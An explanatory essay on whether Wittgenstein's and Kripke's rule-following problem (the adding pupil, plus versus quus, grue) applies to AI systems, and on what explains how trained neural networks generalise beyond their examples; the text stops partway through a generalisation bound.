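# Does the rule-following account of meaning apply to AI systems?

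## What is it to follow a rule, and how does a machine learn one?

The problem of rule-following, in the philosophy of language, is to explain what it is for a person to act on a rule, such as the rule for adding or for using the word "green", and what makes one way of continuing correct and another a mistake. Ludwig Wittgenstein set out the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In 1982 Saul Kripke drew from it the sceptical argument that nothing in a speaker's finite history of using a word settles which rule the speaker has been following. The problem also arises in machine learning, because engineers train AI systems on a finite set of examples and then use them on cases outside that set.

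### The pupil who adds 2

Wittgenstein's main example is a lesson in which a teacher wants a pupil to write out series of numbers on command, beginning with the natural numbers. The pupil copies what the teacher writes, and at first the teacher may guide his hand. Some pupils put the figures down at random, and the lesson ends there. Others make a systematic mistake, such as swapping neighbours to get 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and the teacher may be able to wean them off it like a bad habit. If all goes well, the pupil eventually continues alone. Wittgenstein holds that nobody can state how far the pupil must get before the teacher can say he has mastered the series.

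The teacher then moves on to commands of the form "+n". At "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and the teacher gives him exercises and tests up to 1000. When told to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests that he should have added 2, but the pupil thinks he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes the order as other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

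Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the teacher's rule and the odd rule equally well. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several rules that disagree about new cases. The teacher may reply that she meant 1002 all along, and Wittgenstein does not deny it, in the sense that she would have said "1002" if asked. But she did not have every step in mind when she gave the order, and she had surely not thought of the step from 100,034 to 100,036. Adding an instruction on how to read the first one does not help, because the pupil may interpret that in an odd way too.

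### Why words are like rules

Number series matter to the philosophy of language because meaning something by a word has the same structure as continuing a series by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) compares the two. If someone following "add 2" has reached 10, continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. If someone means blue by "blue", applying the word to a US postbox accords with that meaning and applying it to a ripe tomato does not. In both cases, the person has made only a few applications so far, but the rule or meaning covers an open-ended range of future ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* makes the same point about "green", which any speaker has used only a limited number of times but is ready to apply to new things. An argument that no fact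 settles which rule a person follows would therefore also threaten the idea that people mean anything definite by their words. Kripke's own example, an invented function called quus, resembles the pupil's odd rule because it agrees with addition on the cases so far and departs from it later.

Wittgenstein held that a word gets its meaning from how people use it in a practice, a view known as meaning as use. He wrote that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He rejected the view that a word's meaning is the thing it stands for, because a name keeps its meaning after its bearer dies. He also rejected the view that the meaning is a picture in the mind. The word "cube" may bring to mind a drawing of a cube, but with a suitable method of projection the same drawing can fit a triangular prism, so the picture does not determine how the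 word is used. On his view, use depends on training and custom, and a person goes by a signpost only where people regularly use signposts.

Scholars disagree about how closely Wittgenstein tied meaning to rules. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, defends the usual reading, on which using a word means following the rules for it. His opponents, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, hold that the later Wittgenstein kept only an analogy between using words and following rules, and that use took over the role that rules had played. Child thinks meaning can depend on both use and rules, since chess has its rules because people play it that way, and the word "not" has its rules because people use it that way. If speaking a language does not require following rules, then proving that an AI system follows none would not by itself show that its words are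 meaningless.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

Behaviour conforms to a rule if it fits the rule, whatever its cause, but following a rule means acting because of it. Child gives the example of a parrot or a machine that makes the sounds "2, 4, 6" and so on through "998, 1000, 1002". The sounds conform to "add 2", but the parrot has no sense that 1004 would be wrong after 1000, and it is not trying to follow anything. A person's reason for writing 1002 is that the rule requires it.

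A person can follow a rule in this sense without being able to recite it. A chess player may be unable to state the rules accurately, but she will object when her opponent moves a bishop the wrong way. Child once read the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but only later worked out that "cometh" is a singular form. On his account, he was following the rule before he could put it into words, because he was already treating some uses as correct and others as mistakes.

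Wittgenstein himself raises a difficulty here. If asked why 1002 counts as doing the same as before, the person can only say that it does. Wittgenstein writes that "my reasons will soon give out", and that one then acts without reasons. Glüer and Wikforss think that this leaves nothing to separate the rule-follower from the parrot. Child replies that she still has a reason for writing 1002, even if she has no further reason for thinking that the rule requires it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but Child openly accepts that his account is circular. He explains following a rule in terms of treating something as a rule, and he doubts that anyone can give an account that avoids the circle. His account therefore doesn't provide a simple test of whether a machine is following a rule.

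### How a network learns

Early AI researchers wrote rules into their programs by hand. According to *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), many soon found such rules too brittle for anything beyond highly restricted domains, such as artificial worlds of toy blocks. A neural network is instead a large formula that turns numbers into other numbers using adjustable quantities called weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times.

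Suppose a toy machine takes any number n and outputs n + b, where b is its only weight and starts at 0. The training example is that 8 comes after 6. The machine first outputs 6, so the squared error is (6 − 8)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to b is 2 × (6 + b − 8), which is −4 at the start, and a negative slope means that raising b will reduce the error. The program subtracts a tenth of the slope from b, which raises b to 0.4. On the next round the slope is −3.2 and b rises to 0.72. After twenty rounds b is about 1.98, so the machine outputs very nearly 1002 when given 1000.

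The designer specified the form "n + b" but not the number 2, and that form cannot express the odd pupil's rule. A large network's formula is far more flexible. Training can produce many different sets of weights that agree on the training examples but disagree elsewhere, so the pupil's problem returns.

For a language model, the main stage of training is pretraining. The examples are stretches of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The error is small if that probability was near 1 and large if it was near 0. Nobody labels any of the text as grammar or arithmetic. Engineers then refine the model in post-training. They train it on demonstrations, which are examples of good replies written by people, and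 on ratings, where people or automatic checks score the model's outputs and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve AI capabilities increasingly focus on post-training.

To find out whether a network has done more than memorise, engineers hold some examples back and test it on those. This test is limited because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the rest. A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples it learned from. Cases that resemble those examples are in distribution, and others are out of distribution. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that classical learning theory assumes training and test data share one distribution.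 If a network has trained only on sequences of up to 16 symbols, a sequence of 100 lies outside that distribution, so the theory's guarantees do not apply.

The gap can appear even with a very simple rule, such as the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes how a multilayer perceptron, an early and basic type of network, performs well on this function within the space of its training examples and poorly outside it, and concludes that the network never learned the identity relation at all. This is evidence about one old design and doesn't tell us how current systems behave. But it resembles the lesson Wittgenstein describes, where the tests up to 1000 were in distribution and the request to continue was not.

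### The pupil and the network side by side

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to large language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They regard these models as putting the idea that meaning is use into practice, since everything in them comes from patterns of usage. They treat the training distribution as the counterpart of a speaker's past use. Success on held-out cases, or on any finite set of out-of-distribution cases, then does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. This is correct, but it is also true of people, since a teacher can test a child on only finitely many sums. The argument alone therefore cannot show that networks are in a worse position than people.

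Human pupils and AI systems also both learn from correction. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who guides the pupil by signs of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement, and training a model on ratings of its outputs is at least a rough counterpart. In both cases the learner gets only examples and reactions to its attempts, and has to go on from these to cases it has not been shown.

The differences are harder to judge, for example in giving reasons. Child's machine only recites, so it is easy to dismiss. A present-day language model, if asked, will mark 1004 as an error and cite the rule "add 2", which is more like the chess player than the parrot. Child's example does not show whether the model is treating the rule as a rule or only conforming again, this time to the way people talk about rules.

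A network may also lack the reactions that people share. Wittgenstein's lesson works with most pupils because people tend to respond to training in the same way, and he thought that communication in language depends on such agreement in judgments. A network has no human body or childhood, and how it applies a rule to new cases depends on its design, training procedure and data. But a language model's data are largely human writing, which records how people apply rules in a great many cases. We have to find out by experiment how closely its reactions match ours.

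People and models also differ in what happens after they learn a rule. Barman and colleagues observe that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with judgments already recorded. The contrast is weaker outside testing, since users object to bad answers and developers retrain their models. But an objection usually changes only the text the model is working from in that conversation, and the weights don't change until the developer updates them.

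### Two claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that the rule-following account applies to AI systems may be claiming that it explains how they generalise, for example why a network trained on short sums answers long ones as it does. Or they may be claiming that AI systems mean something by their words. One can accept either claim and reject the other.

Wittgenstein offers little help in predicting how a learner will generalise. He says only that the odd pupil continues the series in the way that comes naturally to him. A person could be convinced that a chatbot means addition by "plus" and still need a quite different theory, about weights and data, to predict where its sums will go wrong.

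A machine might also add without error and mean nothing by it. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. In Fenoglio's view, the standards of correctness remain with the humans in the exchange however capable the system becomes, and no amount of good performance could show otherwise. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system a place in such a practice.

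Experiments can show directly how a system generalises, but they bear on meaning only when combined with a philosophical premise. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports on software agents that, trained by reward alone, developed a shared signalling system without starting from any existing language. The signals were regular and publicly checkable, and the agents used them to coordinate. According to the paper, whether the agents follow a rule or merely accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, and the structural facts are the same either way.

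## What does Kripke's sceptic argue, and is it the problem of induction?

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who surprises his teacher by writing 1004 after 1000. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke instead imagines a speaker who gives the answer everyone expects. A sceptic then asks what makes that answer the right one, given what she meant in the past. Kripke presents this as the argument he found in Wittgenstein, but he does not endorse it.

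### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never one with a number as large as 57. Nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers, so every speaker has some such limit, and 57 simply stands in for it. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

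x quus y = 5, otherwise

The two functions agree on every sum she has done. For example, 56 plus 56 and 56 quus 56 are both 112. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus and wants to go on using the word as before, she should answer 5.

Checking her arithmetic does not answer the sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is correct as arithmetic because it is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic never disputes. It is correct as a use of language only if "+", as she uses it, stands for addition, and the sceptic questions whether it does.

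Kripke intends the problem to cover all words. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells his example of "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs instead. If someone has never seen furniture there, their past use of "table" fits both the ordinary meaning and the meaning of "tabair".

### What the sceptic grants

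Kripke admits that the sceptic's hypothesis is wild. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic lets the speaker cite any fact she likes, granting her perfect memory and complete access to her own mind and behaviour. Kripke also rules out any behaviourist restriction, so she can cite facts that an onlooker could not observe. He adds that even an omniscient God would find no fact that shows she meant plus rather than quus. These concessions prevent the speaker from replying that the fact exists but she has forgotten it or cannot reach it.

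The sceptic asks what a speaker meant by "plus" in the past because he and the speaker need a shared language to argue in. If he began by doubting what "plus" means now, he could not state his question. Once he has shown that nothing settled what she meant yesterday, he can apply the same reasoning to today.

### The argument step by step

Miller (2024), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. With Kripke's conditions written out, it runs as follows:

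1. If the speaker means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history makes this so. (A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions hold.)
2. That fact must pick out the right applications in every case, including cases she has never met. This is the extensionality condition.
3. It must also account for how her answer can be correct or justified, and not only for what she will say. This is the normativity condition.
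4. No fact about her meets both conditions.
5. Therefore, no fact makes it so that she means addition by "+".

Most philosophers accept the extensionality condition. If a fact left open whether the answer to 68 + 57 was 125 or 5, it could not be the fact that she means addition. The normativity condition is more disputed. Kripke thinks that she should not be guessing when she answers 125, and that what she meant should somehow contain directions for the new case.

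Kripke supports step 4 by elimination, so it is only as strong as his list of candidates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ten:

- Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition.
- She may have told herself to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the two heaps had 57 marbles or more.
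- A law such as "x + 0 = x for every number x" is false of quus, which gives 5 for 57 and 0, but the sceptic can reinterpret "every number" too.
- A mental image does not determine its own application, as with Wittgenstein's drawing of a cube.
- A special feeling that accompanies meaning addition would contain no answer to a sum she has never done.
- Her dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what she would say, not what she should.
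- A machine that embodies the function is finite too and can break down, so someone must already know what it is supposed to compute.
- The simplicity of the addition hypothesis may be a reason to prefer it, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypothesis to be about.
- A Fregean sense, which is an abstract meaning independent of anyone's mind, might single out addition, but something about the speaker must still connect her to that sense and not to the sense of "quus".
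- Meaning addition might be a primitive state that consists in nothing else. Kripke concedes that this reply may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate, because he cannot see how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums.

Like much of the list, the counting reply tries to fix the meaning of one rule by using another, and the sceptic can ask the same question about that other rule. If the speaker eventually insists that some rule needs no interpretation, the sceptic asks what makes it different from the others.

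### Two conclusions

The philosopher George Wilson distinguished two possible conclusions of the argument. The basic sceptical conclusion is that no fact about a speaker, of the kind the sceptic asks for, constitutes her meaning one thing by a word rather than another. The radical sceptical conclusion is that nobody ever means anything by any word.

The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we also assume what Kripke calls classical realism, the view that a sentence such as "Jones means addition by 'plus'" gets its meaning from the fact that would make it true. If there can be no such fact, Jones means nothing. Kripke rejects the radical conclusion as self-defeating, because if it were true, the words that state it would be meaningless too. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he accepts the basic conclusion, gives up classical realism, and offers a sceptical solution in which agreement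 and correction in a community justify talk of meaning.

The Wittgenstein scholars Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought this was too generous to the sceptic. An ordinary sceptic about meaning would say that people mean definite things but can never be certain what they mean. Kripke's sceptic denies that there is anything to be certain of, which Baker and Hacker called "conceptual nihilism".

The quus argument can't by itself show that humans mean things and machines don't. Its radical conclusion rules out human meaning too. Its basic conclusion leaves room for human meaning, but only with a further account of what licenses us to say that people mean things. For the argument against AI to work, that account would have to exclude machines.

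### Green, grue and induction

The quus argument looks like the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies us in expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Nelson Goodman gave the problem a new form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an object is grue if it is green before a specified time t and blue from then on.

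Suppose t lies in the future. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green". But the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. This was his reply to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions one. Let "bleen" mean blue before t and green from then on. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen from then on, which also mentions a time.

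Grue and quus are both cases of underdetermination, and in neither case does logic alone exclude the strange hypothesis.

The two problems differ in whether more facts would solve them. Someone who knew every fact about emeralds, including their colour after t, would know whether they were green or grue, and everyone else can wait until t and look. According to Kripke's sceptic, neither complete knowledge nor waiting would settle whether a speaker meant addition or quus. If she says "125" tomorrow, that fits her having meant addition all along, but it also fits her having meant quus and then made a mistake or changed her meaning. The sceptic claims that the rule is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which rule she followed, however much evidence there is. Only the speaker can make a mistake, as she does if she means addition and answers "5", whereas an emerald that turned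 blue would not have got anything wrong.

We can therefore ask two questions about any learner. The inductive question is which rule it will take from finite examples, and how anyone could predict this or find it out. The constitutive question is what fact makes it true that the learner follows or means one rule rather than another. Crispin Wright (2007) puts the constitutive question in a general form, asking how anything could settle that we follow one specific rule when all we have said, thought or done fits indefinitely many.

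Goodman's example can illustrate either the problem of induction or Kripke's problem, which is perhaps why people confuse them. Whether emeralds are green or grue is a question about emeralds, and it takes the meanings of both words as known. Kripke's question, applied to this example, is whether a speaker means green or grue by "green". Kripke drew parallels with Goodman, Hume and W. V. Quine, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that he nevertheless called the problem a new form of scepticism. The parallels with Hume and Goodman are real, but the problem about emeralds does not include the claim that even an omniscient being would fail to find an answer.

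Wright (2012) distinguishes two questions: how I can tell which rule I used to follow, and how I can tell what the rule I grasp requires in this case. The second question remains even for someone who is certain that she means addition, because she can still wonder how she knows that it requires the answer 125.

### Is the challenge about facts or about knowledge?

Kripke's sceptic keeps asking the speaker how she knows what she meant, but he concludes that there is no fact to know. Most commentators treat the questions about knowledge as a way of presenting a metaphysical argument, one about what facts there are. Paul Boghossian, who gave the classic statement of this reading in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), notes that a sceptic about knowledge doubts whether our actual abilities are good enough, whereas Kripke's sceptic supposes that the speaker has access to all the facts.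 If she still cannot defend her answer, there must have been no fact to find. Martin Kusch also reads the argument as metaphysical, but he thinks the dialogue with the sceptic is essential to it, while Boghossian thinks the whole problem can be stated without mentioning the sceptic.

Hannah Ginsborg, in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024) and earlier work, instead reads part of the sceptic's argument as being about knowledge, like Descartes's argument that he cannot rule out that he is dreaming. On her reading, the sceptic argues that the speaker has no evidence that would rule out her having meant quus. So the speaker does not know that she meant addition, and therefore does not know that 125 accords with her earlier uses of "+". But meaning something by an expression requires knowing how to go on with it, so the speaker means nothing by "+".

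Ginsborg mainly objects that the usual reading makes the sceptic too easy to answer. One could reply that there are primitive facts about meaning and that he has overlooked them. Miller, borrowing an argument from Wright, responds that this answer is harder to defend than it looks. People know what they mean without inferring it from evidence, and others normally take their word for it. Yet later behaviour can refute a person's claim to mean something, just as it can refute a claim to be courageous. If a woman says she means addition and then confidently answers 5 whenever the numbers pass some threshold, we will no longer say that she meant addition. Anyone who believes in primitive facts about meaning must explain how she can know, without inference, something that her future behaviour could refute.

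Ginsborg also asks why being unable to justify a belief, even with all the access the sceptic allows, should show that no fact makes it true. Miller answers that the sceptic needs this principle only for meaning, where it is unattractive to suppose that a truth could be beyond all possible evidence, much as it would be strange to say that a joke was funny in a way nobody could ever detect.

Miller seems to have the better case as a reading of Kripke's text, because Kripke appeals to an omniscient God as part of his argument that there is no fact about what a speaker meant. Ginsborg's reading still leads to an interesting reply to the sceptic. She thinks that a speaker can know that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier uses without first knowing what she meant by them. If so, one can answer the sceptic without saying what meaning consists in. Miller rejects this reply too.

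### Asking both questions of a trained network

Suppose engineers train a network on sums in which both numbers are below 57 and then give it 68 + 57. The inductive question is what it will output and why. The engineers can find the output by running the network, and nobody doubts that the question has an answer. The constitutive question is what would make it true that the network was following the rule for addition rather than the rule for quus or no rule at all.

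According to Boghossian, the sceptic grants the speaker access to all the facts about her "previous behavioural, mental, and physical history". No one has such access to a person's history, but engineers can come close to it for a neural network. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and engineers can keep the training examples, the order in which they were used and copies of the weights from each stage of training. They can also rerun the network on any input and record every intermediate quantity. Companies publish little of this for their largest models and may not store all of it, but these are practical limits. If a network had experiences, its weights might not reveal them, but the sceptic has already argued that experiences would not settle what a speaker means.

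Inspecting the network does not let the engineers answer the sceptic, because he granted all this access at the start. Suppose the network outputs 5 and an engineer traces exactly how the weights produced it. The network may have followed quus correctly, followed addition and made a mistake, or followed no rule. The trace and the training record fit all three descriptions. The engineer will probably call the output a mistake, because she built the network to add. But that is a fact about her intentions, and the sceptic can ask what makes those intentions about addition. An output of 125 would not help either, since the sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition on some later input.

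This does not prove that the weights leave the matter open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* discuss a related objection about dispositions, which depends on the difference between logical consistency and metaphysical determination. A fact can make something so even if a description of that fact does not logically imply it. Being H₂O makes a liquid water, for example, although nobody could deduce this from the meaning of "water" alone. Similarly, a complete description of the weights could be logically consistent with both plus and quus even though the weights in fact determined one of them. The *Notes* reply that a defender of such a view must specify the determining fact without presupposing that the speaker means addition. That demand is fair, and reading the weights does not meet it, because the engineer still lacks a principle connecting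 the numbers she has read with what the network means.

If Ginsborg is right about the argument, the engineer's access matters even less. The question would then be whether the network itself knows that 125 is the right way to go on from its earlier answers, and the engineer's knowledge of its weights is not the network's knowledge.

### Is past use the only evidence?

In a popular short version of the paradox, past uses fit many rules, so nothing settles which rule the speaker follows. This assumes that past use is the only relevant evidence, which Kripke does not assume, since past use is only the first kind of evidence he considers.

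The assumption is also false for networks. Two networks trained on the same sums can end up with different weights, so one may output 125 for 68 + 57 and the other something else, and the training examples cannot explain the difference. This shows that a finite training set underdetermines the rule. Showing that the rule is indeterminate would take a separate argument that the weights, design and every other fact about the network also fail to settle it.

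Past use may be a better guide than the sceptic allows. James Shaw, whose argument Verheggen summarises, holds that a speaker meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of her core, good applications of "+". He thinks we can state facts about regularity without mentioning meaning, and he offers this as an answer to only the first half of the challenge. Shaw relies on our ordinary notion of regularity, and Wittgenstein's odd pupil, who thought he was going on in the same way, would presumably disagree about which continuation is regular. If a network outputs 5, addition could still count as the regular continuation of its earlier answers under Shaw's proposal. This makes sense as an account of how people should interpret those answers, but it is less convincing as an account of a rule that the network itself was following.

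Wright thinks the real trouble is a different restriction, that the speaker must infer what she meant from facts that do not already involve meaning. As Miller reports, Wright compares this with a sceptic who doubts that I saw rain yesterday and forbids me to rely on my memory of seeing it. I could cite damp ground, newspaper records and my present impression of remembering, but he could explain them all away. The same method would show that nobody has ever perceived anything. That is absurd, so Wright concludes that some knowledge does not need independent support.

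This is a strong reply for people, who do seem to know what they mean without working it out, but it is harder to use for a language model. A model that outputs "I meant addition" has produced another piece of text, and whether that text expresses knowledge of what the model meant is part of the question.

### Is meaning normative?

Kripke's other contested premise is that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". If the speaker means addition, it follows that she should answer 125, not that she will, since she may be tired or careless.

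The premise seems to give a quick argument against meaning in machines. A network's weights determine what it will output but not what it should output, so its meaning cannot consist in them. The same argument applies to a human brain, so anyone who uses it against networks has to find something about people, other than their brains, that determines what they should say.

Critics deny that meaning implies any such "should". Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that if "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others. But they think this only sorts uses into correct and incorrect, and does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. A fairground ride may have a minimum height, which a child either meets or does not, but no child is obliged to be tall. A liar who calls a red car green has used the word incorrectly in this sense, since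 what he says is false, but he has not violated its meaning. He relies on that meaning to deceive. If he has done something he ought not to do, it is because lying is wrong. On this view, a speaker's reasons for applying words correctly come from elsewhere, such as her wish to communicate.

Boghossian's 1989 statement of the premise shows how easy it is to conflate the two ideas. He described the normativity of meaning as a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, but he also said that this fact yields truths about how a speaker ought to apply them. The critics accept the first claim and reject the second. By 2005 Boghossian had himself become a critic of the thesis that meaning is normative.

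Defenders have replied by weakening or changing the thesis. Daniel Whiting holds that meaning gives speakers permission to apply words correctly and an obligation not to apply them incorrectly, but that other considerations can override both. In *Going on as one ought*, Ginsborg argues that the debate began from a mistaken assumption, because the normativity Kripke had in mind is not correctness in the sense of truth or warrant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only hypothetical prescriptions in mind. These tell someone what to do if she has a certain aim, for example to answer 125 if she wants to accord with what she meant before. The critics had mainly attacked the stronger claim that meaning binds speakers whatever their aims.

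The critics seem right that correctness alone does not create an obligation. The sceptic's argument would survive even if they are right, because the extensionality condition needs only the distinction between correct and incorrect applications, which they accept. He could still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect. However, the quick argument against machines would lose its main premise. Anyone who denies that a network means addition would have to show that nothing about the network, or its place among its users, picks out addition over quus. On the hypothetical reading, the network would also need an aim on which the "should" depends. Its developers and users certainly have such aims, but it is much less clear whether the network has any of its own.

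## Why does a trained network go on one way rather than another?

Running a network on 68 + 57 shows what it outputs but not why. The training examples cannot fully explain the output either, because very many functions fit them.

### How many functions fit the examples

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose engineers train a network on the sums of every pair in which both numbers are below 57. The network gets 57 × 57 = 3,249 examples, about a third of the total, which leaves 6,751 pairs outside the training set. If any whole number from 0 to 198 may be an answer, each of those pairs has 199 possible answers, so 199⁶⁷⁵¹ functions agree with every training example. That number has 15,520 digits. Addition is one of these functions. Quus, which gives 5 for all 6,751 remaining pairs, is another. Nearly all the others have no pattern that anyone could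 describe briefly.

A learner that picked one of these functions at random would get a new sum right about once in 199 attempts. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than this on new cases if every function is equally likely to be correct. The table shows why. Whatever a learner outputs for 68 + 57, exactly one in 199 of the functions that fit the examples gives the same output. Averaged over all those functions, every learner scores 1/199 on the new pairs, so one that always answers 5 does as well as one that adds.

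The theorem counts only cases outside the training set, and it gives every possible target function the same weight. The equal weighting is the important assumption, because the functions people want networks to learn are not a random selection. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) concludes that learners that favour simple functions will generalise well only if simple functions also describe the data, and will probably do worse on nearly random data. So if a network generalises, something besides its training examples must make it favour some functions over others, and the favoured functions must suit the problem.

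Machine-learning researchers call whatever leads a network to generalise one way rather than another its inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review article, traces the idea to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise those examples. The review presents this as a formal answer to Hume's problem of induction. Mitchell's result seems closer to a precise statement of the problem, since it shows that a learner needs assumptions but not which ones are true.

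### What narrows the field

A network's design rules out some functions before training starts, as the toy machine's form, n + b, ruled out the odd pupil's rule. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, use the same weights at every position in a picture, so they treat a pattern in one corner much as they would in another. But the design of a large network rules out very little, so it can explain the outcome only by making some functions easier to reach in training than others.

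Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, and he thinks it works better than ruling functions out. In his example, engineers fit a formula with many powers of x to points on a straight line. Infinitely many curves pass through those points. If the training error includes a penalty on the size of each coefficient, and the penalty rises steeply with the power of x, training will settle on the straight line or something very close to it. If the points come from a more complicated curve, training will use the formula's higher powers, because missing the points would add more to the training error than the penalty does.

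The training data also narrow the possibilities, by an amount that depends on where the examples come from as well as how many there are. Quus gives the wrong sum for 6,751 of the 10,000 pairs. If engineers drew ten examples at random from the whole table, the chance that none would be among those pairs is about 1 in 76,000. The other 3,249 pairs, in which both numbers are below 57, are no evidence against quus because it gives the correct sum for them.

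Training also starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained one network 1,000 times on the same examples and got many different functions, all of which fit. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew whole sets of weights at random until one fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones, which is evidence that the small corrective steps of training are not the main reason a network learns one of these functions rather than another. His explanation is that, in a large network, vastly more settings of the weights fit the data and generalise well than fit the data and generalise badly.

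### A measured preference for simple functions

Mingard and colleagues tested this explanation on a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, giving the output for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The team set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how well its string compresses, so a string that repeats 01 throughout counts as very simple and one with no pattern counts as very complex.

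Simple functions kept turning up in the untrained network, whereas a network with no bias would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, so a function of complexity K had a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about as likely to compute one of the many complex functions as one of the few simple ones.

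To test whether this bias made the network generalise, the team compared it with a less biased version. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made clearly fewer errors than the weakly biased one, and a learner that chose at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough to make up for the number of complex functions.

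This is good evidence about small networks. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, though they could not calculate all the probabilities in those cases. They think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training process introduces. They present their result only as an explanation of why big, flexible networks generalise at all.

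A bias towards simple functions also doesn't necessarily lead a network to the right one. In the strongly biased network, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems, because they probably rely on superficial features that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

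### Fifteen more bits

For sums, the length of a rule is easier to measure than the compressibility of a table. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Suppose the program for quus is 15 bits longer than the program for plus, because it must also include the condition about 57 and the answer 5. If a learner gives each function a starting probability in proportion to 2 to the minus length, plus is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as probable as quus. Sums of numbers below 57 fit both functions, so the ratio stays at 32,768 to 1 however many of them the learner sees. A single sum that includes a number of 57 or more would rule out one of the two functions.

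Quus is only one of many alternatives to plus, however. If 32,768 different rules each took 15 more bits than plus, together they would be as probable as plus alone. This is why, in the balance that Mingard and colleagues measured, a slightly weaker bias leads to much worse generalisation.

Wilson uses a starting probability of this kind to state a guarantee. Suppose a function takes K bits to describe and makes no errors on n examples, each drawn independently at random. Then, with 95% confidence, its error rate on further examples from the same source is at most

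√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

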